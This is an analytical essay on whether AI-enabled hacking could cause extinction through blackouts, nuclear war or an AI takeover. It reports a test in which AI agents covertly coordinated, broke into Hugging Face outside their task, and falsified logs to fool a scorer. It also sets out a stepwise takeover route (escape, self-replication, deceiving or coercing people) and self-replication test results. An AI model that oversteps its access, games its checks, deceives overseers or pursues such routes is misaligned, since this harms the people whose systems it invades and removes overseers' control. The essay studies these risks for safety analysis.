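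The claim also depends on the whole country losing power, engineers restoring almost nothing for a year, and other countries sending little help. An electromagnetic pulse might make the first two more likely by damaging equipment everywhere at once. A cyberattack would leave most tractors, lorries and generators working, but they would still need fuel, and pumping and refining it takes electricity.

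Still, people in 1860 had wells, horses and hand tools, and a large share of them farmed. Most Americans today live in cities that depend on electric pumps for water and on lorries for food. *Extinction of the human species* (Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies broke down. People can survive only a few days without water, and without food they would starve in much less than a year.

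There is no good evidence that 90% of people would die, or that only 0.4% would die if deliveries of food and water stopped completely. The death toll would depend mostly on how much food and water people could still deliver by other means.

### Growing food without industry

Researchers have studied how "global catastrophic infrastructure loss" would affect the food supply. They use the term for a loss of electricity, and of the industries that rely on it, across most of the world for more than a year. Factories would stop making fertiliser and pesticides, and farmers would run out of diesel.

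*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates what this would do to yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. It uses a statistical model of how yields in different places vary with inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, and then removes those inputs. In the first year, while farmers ration their stocks, yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, yields are 35% to 48% below today's. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia lose up to 75%, while most African countries lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

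Even after these losses, farms would produce roughly half as much as they do now. People directly eat only a little more than half of the world's crop calories, and most of the rest goes to animals or fuel. If people ate the crops now fed to animals, half a harvest might provide nearly as many calories as they now get from eating crops directly.

Getting the food to them would be much harder. A farm in Iowa or Ukraine can produce far more than its neighbours need, but without diesel, working traffic signals or electronic payments, people would struggle to move the surplus to cities. Replacing farm machines with human labour would also mean moving millions of people out of cities and teaching them to farm. The yield model doesn't account for these problems or for fighting over food, and it doesn't estimate deaths.

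Moersdorf and colleagues name cyberattacks as one possible cause of a worldwide power failure, along with solar storms, pandemics and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere. But their model assumes the failure has already happened, so it provides no evidence that hackers could cause it. The crop yield estimates are for a worldwide failure that outlasts a farming season, which is far more severe than the regional blackout a capable state could probably cause today.

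The regional differences make extinction less likely. The places that depend least on electricity would lose the least food, and hundreds of millions of people live in them.

### If 99% of people died

If 99% of the world's 8 billion people died, 80 million would remain. By rough estimates, that is as many as were alive three or four thousand years ago, when there were already cities, writing and metal tools. If a second disaster killed 99% of those survivors, 800,000 people would remain. A third such disaster would leave 8,000, which is more than the few thousand that Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks could revive the species.

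The 80 million would also live in many different places. Suppose they live in 100 separate regions of 800,000 people each, and each region has a 90% chance of dying out. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 100 regions die out is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Extinction becomes likely only if the same thing kills people in every region, such as a disease that reaches all of them or an enemy that hunts them down.

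Luisa Rodriguez made a detailed case for survival in a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In one of her scenarios, which is close to what a cyberattack might do, half of humanity dies and the systems that supply food, water and power may collapse, but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. She expects survivors to compete violently for what is left in shops and warehouses. Those goods would then keep a smaller number of people alive for one to ten years, during which they could learn to farm, hunt and gather. She expects tens of millions of people to survive indefinitely.

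Tens of millions of people is about 1% of today's population or less, so this argument for survival is still compatible with almost everyone dying. Rodriguez thought extinction within a generation was exceedingly unlikely in this scenario. She was less confident about a scenario in which 99.99% of people die, and she did not address whether the survivors would ever rebuild an advanced civilisation.

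In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gives reasons to think survivors could rebuild civilization. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people tend to develop them when conditions allow. Survivors would also have a head start, with domesticated crops and animals, books, and metal they could salvage from ruins instead of mining.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches a similar view of extinction after reviewing the research on asteroids, disease, nuclear war, climate change and AI. To cause extinction, he argues, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. He calls this "a very high bar", even for several disasters together. He discusses power failures only as a consequence of other catastrophes, and gives no route from them to extinction.

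A cyberattack would also leave survivors with a better environment than most of the disasters he considers. It would not block sunlight, as smoke from a nuclear war might, or introduce a new disease. Soil, rivers and seeds would be much as they were. Without power, some dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors could fail and flood or poison the land around them, but not the whole world.

### What could stop a recovery

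ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Their descendants are alive today, which supports the view that humanity would survive. The case is much less encouraging about recovery, because the great indigenous states fell and European colonists took most of the land. Survivors of a worldwide collapse might likewise come under the control of whichever group kept its weapons and organisation.

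Survivors might also find it harder to industrialise than people did the first time. Britain began with coal near the surface, and people have since used up much of the coal, oil and metal ore that is easy to reach. Scrap metal could replace some of the ore, but the ruins would hold no comparable supply of oil. Survivors might also lack the necessary knowledge, since much of it now exists only on computers, and a printed chemistry textbook doesn't teach anyone how to run a fertiliser factory. These are good reasons to expect a slow recovery, but they don't show that people could never find another way to industrialise, for example with wood, water power and wind.

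A slow recovery leaves more time for something else to go wrong. If 80 million people survived and their population grew by 1% a year, it would take about 460 years to reach 8 billion again. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the growth rate of farming societies before industrialization, it would take about 4,600 years.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. The chance is less than 1 in 190 over 4,600 years and less than 1 in 1,900 over 460 years. The estimate applies fairly well to survivors of a catastrophe, because for most of that history people lived in small groups without advanced technology. However, survivors from a modern city would lack those people's knowledge of how to live off the land. The estimate also leaves out dangers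 that people have created, such as stored pathogens, leftover weapons and a warmer climate.

ÓhÉigeartaigh takes a combination of disasters more seriously than any single one. He points out that some of the worst mass extinctions in the Earth's history probably involved several stresses at once. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs hit a world that huge volcanic eruptions had already damaged. He argues that a civilisation weakened by nuclear war might not have the resources to divert an asteroid. A worldwide blackout could also leave people unable to respond to a second disaster. That disaster is much more likely to be a pandemic than an asteroid, and a country without electricity could hardly develop a vaccine.

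How much a blackout adds to the risk of extinction therefore depends on what disaster follows it. The blackout adds little if an engineered disease would probably have killed everyone anyway, but much more if a working civilisation would have contained the disease. Nobody has good estimates of how often civilisation would have contained it, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says that interacting disasters are especially hard to assign probabilities to.

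Link 5 therefore looks very unlikely after a cyberattack alone, and less likely than after a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic of similar size. It would be more likely if the attacker stayed active and kept destroying what survivors rebuilt.

### Studying collapse in advance

Konstantinoudis and Riou had no data on causes of death or on when each area got its power back. If health authorities linked those records after every large outage, they could see whether the daily death rate rises as a long blackout continues, and whether the extra deaths come from failed medical equipment or from a lack of water. A daily rate that stayed near one in 100,000 for weeks would be strong evidence against the 90% claim, at least where help still arrives.

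To test the harder case on a small scale, engineers could measure how many people a city's wells, rivers and hand pumps could supply without electricity, and governments could publish how many days of food are within walking or cycling distance of each district. If most large cities could supply drinking water and basic food for three months, link 4 would look unlikely even after a long power failure. If most would run out in a week, the death toll would depend almost entirely on how fast the power came back.

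Researchers could check the farming estimates by growing wheat and rice for several seasons without fertiliser, pesticides or diesel, on ordinary farms with inexperienced workers. The yields would show whether the estimated 48% loss is too high or too low.

Link 5 is harder to test because researchers can't experiment with the collapse of civilisation, but they could map which regions could feed themselves, save their own seed and make simple tools without trade. A collapse would be very unlikely to end in extinction if there were hundreds of such regions on every inhabited continent. If there were only a dozen, and they shared a climate or depended on the same imported seed, one more disaster might kill the remaining survivors.

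## Whether a cyberattack could start a nuclear war

A cyberattack that started a nuclear war could kill a large share of humanity without causing a long blackout, so this path to catastrophe does not depend on the steps with the least evidence behind them.

The most worrying target is a state's nuclear command, control and communications system. It includes the satellites and radars that watch for launches, the centres that combine their data, and the channels that carry orders to missiles, submarines and aircraft. Ronald Reagan ordered a review of the American system after the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into it by accident. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) points out that the United States has become more dependent on computers since then. A modernisation programme that began in 2017 devotes over $77 billion to replacing old analogue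 equipment with digital systems.

### Four routes from a hack to a launch

Hackers might trick a government into thinking that enemy missiles are on the way. Warning data come from many sensors, so false readings from one would usually conflict with the rest. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, thinks the centres that combine the data are a greater weakness. In her view, the most dangerous attack would alter information there without shutting anything down, because operators who found a few false readings might stop trusting any of the data. Forces already on high alert could then launch by mistake.

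A government might also launch because it fears that hackers are about to disable its weapons. Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, warned in 1987 that the superpowers could fear for their command systems so much that they would "take seriously the need to strike first". Schneider thinks it would take little to make a small nuclear power such as North Korea launch. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows a first strike if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems to be coming.

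Secrecy adds to this danger. Johansmeyer notes that a cyber weapon often loses its value once the other side learns of it and can fix the flaw. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that states therefore have reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a nuclear crisis. Both governments might then refuse to back down, one because it thinks its missiles work and the other because it knows those missiles would fail.

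An attack could also lead to nuclear war by damaging equipment that serves both nuclear and ordinary forces. The nuclear security expert James Acton calls this sharing of equipment "entanglement". If the United States and China were at war, each would want to attack the other's satellites and communications to hamper its ordinary forces. Acton argues, in a passage that Schneider quotes, that such attacks could also badly damage the nuclear command systems of one or both sides. A side whose systems were damaged might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

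Spying could cause the same misunderstanding before any fighting began. An intruder who only wants to copy data may need the same access as one who wants to shut the system down, so the country that finds the intruder can't easily tell what the intruder intends.

Finally, a government might retaliate with nuclear weapons if hackers killed a great many of its citizens by attacking power, water or hospitals. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. But essential services would have to fail first, so this route skips fewer steps in the chain than the others. The government would also have to identify the attacker, which Johansmeyer says is hard to do quickly and confidently enough to justify retaliation.

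### What AI could add

AI models have mostly found flaws in widely used software, and nuclear command systems are much harder to reach. According to Schneider, hackers trying to break into a command centre would have to tap cables in the enemy's territory or intercept encrypted signals within line of sight. To tamper with the weapons, they would have to infiltrate the supply chain for parts such as computer chips, which takes years of planning. AI could help spies study a copy of the software, but it would do little to help them obtain one.

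The people and equipment around nuclear weapons are easier targets. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, concluded in 2025 that AI and other new technologies would open new paths to nuclear escalation and expose nuclear forces to more attacks, particularly on the people who keep them secure. It also thought they could make governments more confident in their warning systems. That would make false alarms less dangerous, so AI could either raise or lower the overall risk of a cyberattack starting a nuclear war.

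An AI agent might also break into a military system without anyone ordering it to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. That incident had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but if a government found a foreign agent doing the same in a satellite control network during a crisis, it would have to guess whether another government had sent it.

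### A wargame with 580 players

There is no public data on how leaders react when hackers get into their nuclear command systems, so Schneider and colleagues ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. The sessions took place at Harvard, the US Naval War College and other locations, including some in Norway and Thailand. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally powerful neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

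The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned only that they had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. Some learned only that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. The rest learned both or neither. The teams then wrote down what they would do.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Hacked the enemy's nuclear command system, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
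|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a weakness of its own | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | No exploit supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | No exploit supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. If the four groups were about the same size, around nine teams used them in the second, and all nine had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, chance alone would produce this result less than 1% of the time. The difference between 21% and 11% is perhaps six teams versus three, which could easily be chance.

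The results are evidence against the idea that fear of hacking leads directly to a first strike. Among players whose team had only a weakness, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

Fear affected the teams less directly, though. To make sure they could still retaliate, some let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the decision to launch. One team told its commanders to launch if the enemy successfully attacked the command system, even if there had been no nuclear attack. Under that order, a false report of hacking could start a nuclear war.

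The exploit itself was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to knock out the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them relied on hacking the command system. Nineteen of those combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players thought hacking was less provocative than bombing because it was covert. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, although nobody had told them such an attack would work.

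The strongest reason to think AI could make nuclear war more likely is that a model that builds exploits quickly might lead more governments to believe they can disarm an enemy, whether or not they can. The enemy might then have good reason to fear for its weapons.

But we can't treat the 21% as an estimate of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons, because the game shows what people might do with an extraordinarily good exploit. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made it more powerful than a real one is likely to be, so that if it had no effect on the players, a weaker one probably wouldn't either.

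The teams also had no live opponent, and nobody's weapons failed. The game therefore tested how people respond to news of a weakness, which may differ from how they would respond if they lost contact with their submarines during a war. Only 16% of players said they had nuclear expertise.

### What surveys and officials add

Ordinary people also tend towards restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose how to respond to a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose to escalate further.

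Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used survey experiments to examine whether people see a cyberattack as less escalatory than a physical attack with equal effects. They concluded, in Schneider's later summary, that hacking may not provoke the same emotions as more visible uses of state power. If so, even a destructive cyberattack might create less pressure for revenge than a bombing. Public support for retaliation also seems to depend on agreement about who was responsible. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found a consistent effect when both American parties agreed.

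These surveys are mainly relevant to retaliation for attacks on civilians, because an elected leader has to consider what voters want. They are much less informative about false warnings, because a president who thinks missiles are 15 minutes away has no time to consult the public, and has intelligence and advisers that survey respondents lack. Surveys also measure how a large group tends to behave, whereas a nuclear launch may depend on one unusual person. If 18% of leaders would escalate, a country could still face one of them even though most leaders would show restraint.

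Experienced players can narrow that gap a little. In early 2023, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games with people who had at least ten years in national security, and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. But the games concerned AI across the rival's whole national security system. Players might react quite differently to learning that a rival can disable their own country's missiles than to learning that its analysts have better AI.

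### Restraint in real conflicts

Real conflicts offer stronger evidence than war games because their leaders have something to lose. Schneider reviews studies of large numbers of cyber incidents and of hacking during wars, and the studies do not find that hacking makes crises more violent. Lonergan suggests in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy helps, because the victim and the attacker can more easily de-escalate if both can pretend that nothing happened.

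Lonergan makes an exception for hacking that threatens nuclear command systems, where a government might escalate without having meant to. The record of past cyberattacks is reassuring, but it contains hardly any public cases of that kind. It is therefore good evidence that a government is unlikely to answer a cyberattack on its power grid with nuclear weapons, but weak evidence about what a government would do if it lost contact with its missiles during a war.

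RAND researchers examined six ways that AI could cause a major war and concluded in 2025 that none was likely to trigger one directly. They think nuclear deterrence, human oversight and leaders' usual preference for managing crises will continue to restrain governments.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that governments have good reasons not to let AI make launch decisions. An enemy could feed the system misleading data, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to train it on. But teams in the wargame were willing to automate launches once they feared that hackers could cut them off. Governments may likewise be less careful in a crisis than when they write policy in peacetime.

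### A hotline for AI incidents

The United States and China are trying to make misunderstandings less likely. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides had discussed the risks of out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The White House document did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or who would run it, the news site Arab48 reported.

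In November, Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

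Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to warn each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The channel could help most when an AI agent enters another country's systems by accident. China, for example, could warn the United States about the agent before American officers found it and took it for a deliberate attack. The channel would help less when a government had hacked the system on purpose, because that government would have little reason to admit it and the other government might not believe a denial. The channel also excludes Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

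### Would a nuclear war end humanity?

Even if hackers started a nuclear war, most researchers who have studied the question expect some people to survive. A RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

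Famine would probably kill the most people. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so crops fail far from the fighting. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and a war between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. They assumed that countries would stop trading food.

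These estimates also depend on how much the cities burn and how high the smoke rises. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found much less cooling than earlier studies had.

Vermeer argues that even if an AI aimed the weapons at the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. By Xia's estimate, the deaths would easily satisfy link 4, mass death, but more than a billion people would survive, in a colder world than the survivors of a blackout would face.

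Future arsenals could be more dangerous. Commenters on an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, raised the possibility that countries might build more or different weapons, and the post's author agreed to limit the claim to present risks. Countries had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War, about six times as many as today.

A commenter on another post there, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but worries that it could wreck international cooperation and lead countries to release biological weapons while their defences were destroyed. The commenter thinks most of the existential risk comes from what follows the war.

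A small increase in the chance of nuclear war would matter a lot even if extinction were impossible. If AI hacking added 1 in 10,000 (an invented number) to the yearly chance of a war that would kill 5 billion people, the expected toll would be 500,000 deaths a year, far more than cyberattacks have caused so far. Nuclear war is therefore a much better reason to worry about AI hacking than blackouts are, although on current evidence such a war would be more likely to end in catastrophe than in extinction.

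### Testing the weakest assumptions

Researchers could repeat the wargame with current and former officials, a live opponent and a more realistic exploit. They could tell some teams that an AI built the exploit and give its success rate in tests, to see whether this makes players more willing to attack. In other games, the team's own missiles could stop responding halfway through. If experienced players still held back, fear of losing weapons would seem much less likely to cause a nuclear war. If they launched, or let junior commanders decide whether to launch, the reassuring results from 2023 would no longer apply to the most dangerous situation, in which a country is losing control of its own missiles.

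Governments could also let the best AI models search copies of their own warning and command systems for flaws, on isolated networks. The most useful things to measure would be how often a model could alter warning data without the operators noticing, and how long the operators took to check the data against another source. If they caught every false alarm within a few minutes, AI would add little to the risk of a mistaken launch. Much of this would have to stay secret, but the United States and China could at least practise using their new channel and time how long a warning takes to get from an AI company to the other country's leader, because a warning that takes hours would be useless if missiles arrive in half an hour.

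## Whether hacking could let an AI system or a small group seize power

Hacking looks very unlikely to cause extinction directly, because it is difficult to keep the electricity off for months. But that difficulty offers little protection against a seizure of power, which doesn't require a blackout. Even some people who are otherwise sceptical take this danger seriously, whether it comes from an escaped AI or a state.

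### From stolen computers to control over people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the AI version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or military strategy. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off, even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

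In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that an AI system would not need to be much cleverer than people to defeat them if there were enough copies of it. By his rough estimate, a company that had just trained a human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

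Taken together, their arguments suggest a sequence like this:

1. A misaligned AI slips out of its developers' control, or misuses access that they have already given it.
2. It uses software flaws to take over other computers, and steals or earns money to rent more.
3. It runs copies of itself in many places, so that closing one data centre does not stop it.
4. It pays, deceives or threatens people into working for it.
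5. It gains physical means, such as weapons, factories, robots, or data centres that its opponents can't reach.
6. It uses them to disempower people and to keep them from regaining control.

Hacking helps an AI system most with gaining control of computers and spreading copies of itself. It helps little with building a factory, and it does not explain why the AI would have the wrong goal.

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the claims in a more general version of the argument, covering the years to 2070. Each probability is conditional on the claims above it being true.

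| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
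| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These are one person's judgements from before today's AI agents existed.

The table is still useful for seeing how much hacking might matter. Suppose perfect computer security would cut the fifth probability from 40% to 30% (the 30% is invented for illustration). The total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%, so hacking would contribute about a quarter of the risk on Ord's measure. The rest would remain because an AI could also gain power by persuading people, or by doing jobs they had willingly handed over to it.

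Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions, abilities and opportunities to act that people could lose control of them. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction must then trigger the loss of control. Hacking could give an AI system resources and permissions that nobody meant to grant, but it could not make the system misaligned. Stix and colleagues think it very likely that society will face a threat of this kind at some point, though they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

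### Amodei's botnet warning

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the best-known recent warning about the early steps, written in response to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Amodei accepted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents with greater abilities could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely, might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

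Some accounts made the claim more modest. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, for example, reports it as a takeover of "large parts" of the internet. The objections are much stronger against the original wording.

In either version, Amodei describes a catastrophe rather than extinction. The damage, hundreds of billions of dollars, is roughly what cybercrime already costs the world in a year on Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate, and less than the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth claim. Amodei adds that the scale of damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He does not explain how the botnet would lead to lasting control over people, or give a probability that the agents would be misaligned in the way he fears.

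Stix and colleagues divide losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. In a "deviation", the harm is small and people can contain it fairly easily. In a "bounded" loss of control, the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a deviation, and Amodei's botnet would be a bounded loss if people could eventually remove it.

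Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security specialists about the prediction. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said swarms of agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

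Both could be right. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage after its makers got in through one Ukrainian accounting program, and it came nowhere near taking over the entire internet. Amodei's dollar figure is therefore easier to defend than his description of the attack. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a more cautious forecast in October. According to Rai, he called the recent incidents early warning shots and said today's systems could not yet do as much damage as might become possible. He added, by Rai's account, that major incidents could come as early as 2027.

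### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best public evidence about the July incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test of exploit-building on which Claude Mythos Preview had done well. Each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat.

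The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

This is strong evidence of the agents' ability because they broke into a real company and moved through its systems, whereas AISI's cyber ranges are simulations. The agents also divided up the work. While one agent was active, it issued around a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and others passed work on in turn. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

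But they did not find a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access and the period METR examined came to an end. They also had unusual freedom. For one of the two models, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents ran on the other, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The evidence about intent is more mixed. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

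VOA had reported that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, but METR's account is less alarming. METR found deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the records it studied, all of them small experiments. Where the agents gave a reason for tampering, they were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

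The agents seem to have attacked a company to get a passing score, and they did not need a plan to rule the world to do that. This fits Carlsmith's argument that power is useful for almost any goal. According to Greenblatt, some agents joined partly to get shared infrastructure or login details, which a more ambitious system would need on a larger scale.

Other behaviour fits the takeover story less well, because some agents put the group's research ahead of their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and a number crashed or ended their own runs to give the others information. Such a group might be dangerous because its members cooperate so readily, but a takeover would also require goals that last much longer than a test.

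METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not question the main model. There were too many transcripts for them to read, so they had most of them read by one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often described the agents' behaviour too charitably. METR did not investigate the agents' further compromises of OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI reports took place after 13 July. Its agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the question on which the takeover argument most depends.

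Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* mentions other incidents from 2026: Anthropic's Claude breached three organisations during security tests, Meta disclosed something similar, and AISI recorded an agent that invented identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. These incidents suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. The AISI case is particularly relevant because a takeover would need human help, and that agent tried to get it by deception. But none of these reports describes an AI seeking lasting control over people.

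### Could an AI keep copies of itself running?

Before the break-in, AISI had tested some of the skills an escaped AI would need. Its RepliBench tests (2025) cover obtaining a copy of a model's weights, getting money and computing power, installing the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 AISI reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

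These results measure only ability, because the testers told the models what to do, and they measure each skill separately. If an escape had four stages and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would get through all four only 13% of the time. A system that could keep trying would do better, though each failure might alert someone. The best current models are much better at hacking than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 2025 results probably understate what AI can now do.

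Human hackers who stole a misaligned model and ran it without its developer's monitoring would do part of this work for it.

### Who owns the computers

An ordinary botnet costs little to maintain because the hijacked devices do the work. The operator of an AI botnet also has to run the AI. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this puts a "clear leash" on it. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch for suspicious activity and cut them off. If they use an open-source model, no provider can cut them off, but somebody has to pay for the computing power.

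Suppose each agent costs $2 an hour to run. A thousand agents would cost $48,000 a day, which a successful gang of thieves could afford. A million would cost $48 million a day, or about $17.5 billion a year. The $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from Bybit would run a million agents for about a month. An AI could steal computing power instead of renting it, but the more it stole, the more likely the owners would be to notice that their machines had slowed down or their bills had jumped.

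Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies assumes they run on the developer's own computers, so it applies to an AI that has not escaped, not to one that must find its own computers. If a company already runs huge numbers of misaligned copies for its business, it is already paying for their computing power. The copies would only need to avoid suspicion until their developers relied on them too heavily to switch them off easily.

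It is hard to judge from the July incident whether anyone would notice in time. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, about two months before the attack. This shows that a developer can fail to stop a great deal of coordination on its own computers. But the agents also left an enormous written record, including their reasoning, which METR used to work out what they had done. An escaped AI would leave its developer no such record.

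The gap between digital and physical power is a better reason for doubt. Stuxnet and the French refrigerator attacks show that software can damage equipment, but an AI would have to keep equipment working to stay in power. It would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, all of which people currently supply. If it blacked out a continent, it might cut off its own electricity.

Karnofsky replies that an AI could recruit people by paying them, lying to them, blackmailing them or promising them good treatment after it wins, and that with enough human allies it could secure machines that its opponents could not easily unplug. This seems possible for an AI with a great deal of money and skill at persuasion. But recruiting enough people to guard data centres, run power stations and make chips would be far more conspicuous than hijacking computers, and any recruit could expose the plan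 by going to the police.

People might also choose to give AI systems control of weapons, factories and power stations. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military competition to encourage this. Hacking would then matter less, because the AI would already control the machinery. A misaligned system with that control would be more dangerous than today's agents, even if every software flaw were patched.

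Some of the most serious warnings are about AI systems much more capable than today's, so the obstacles current systems face may be poor evidence of what those systems could do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, meaning more reliable ways of giving AI the goals its developers intend. He added that "most people could die", Axios reports. His concern would remain even if superintelligence were bad at finding software flaws, since it could use other means.

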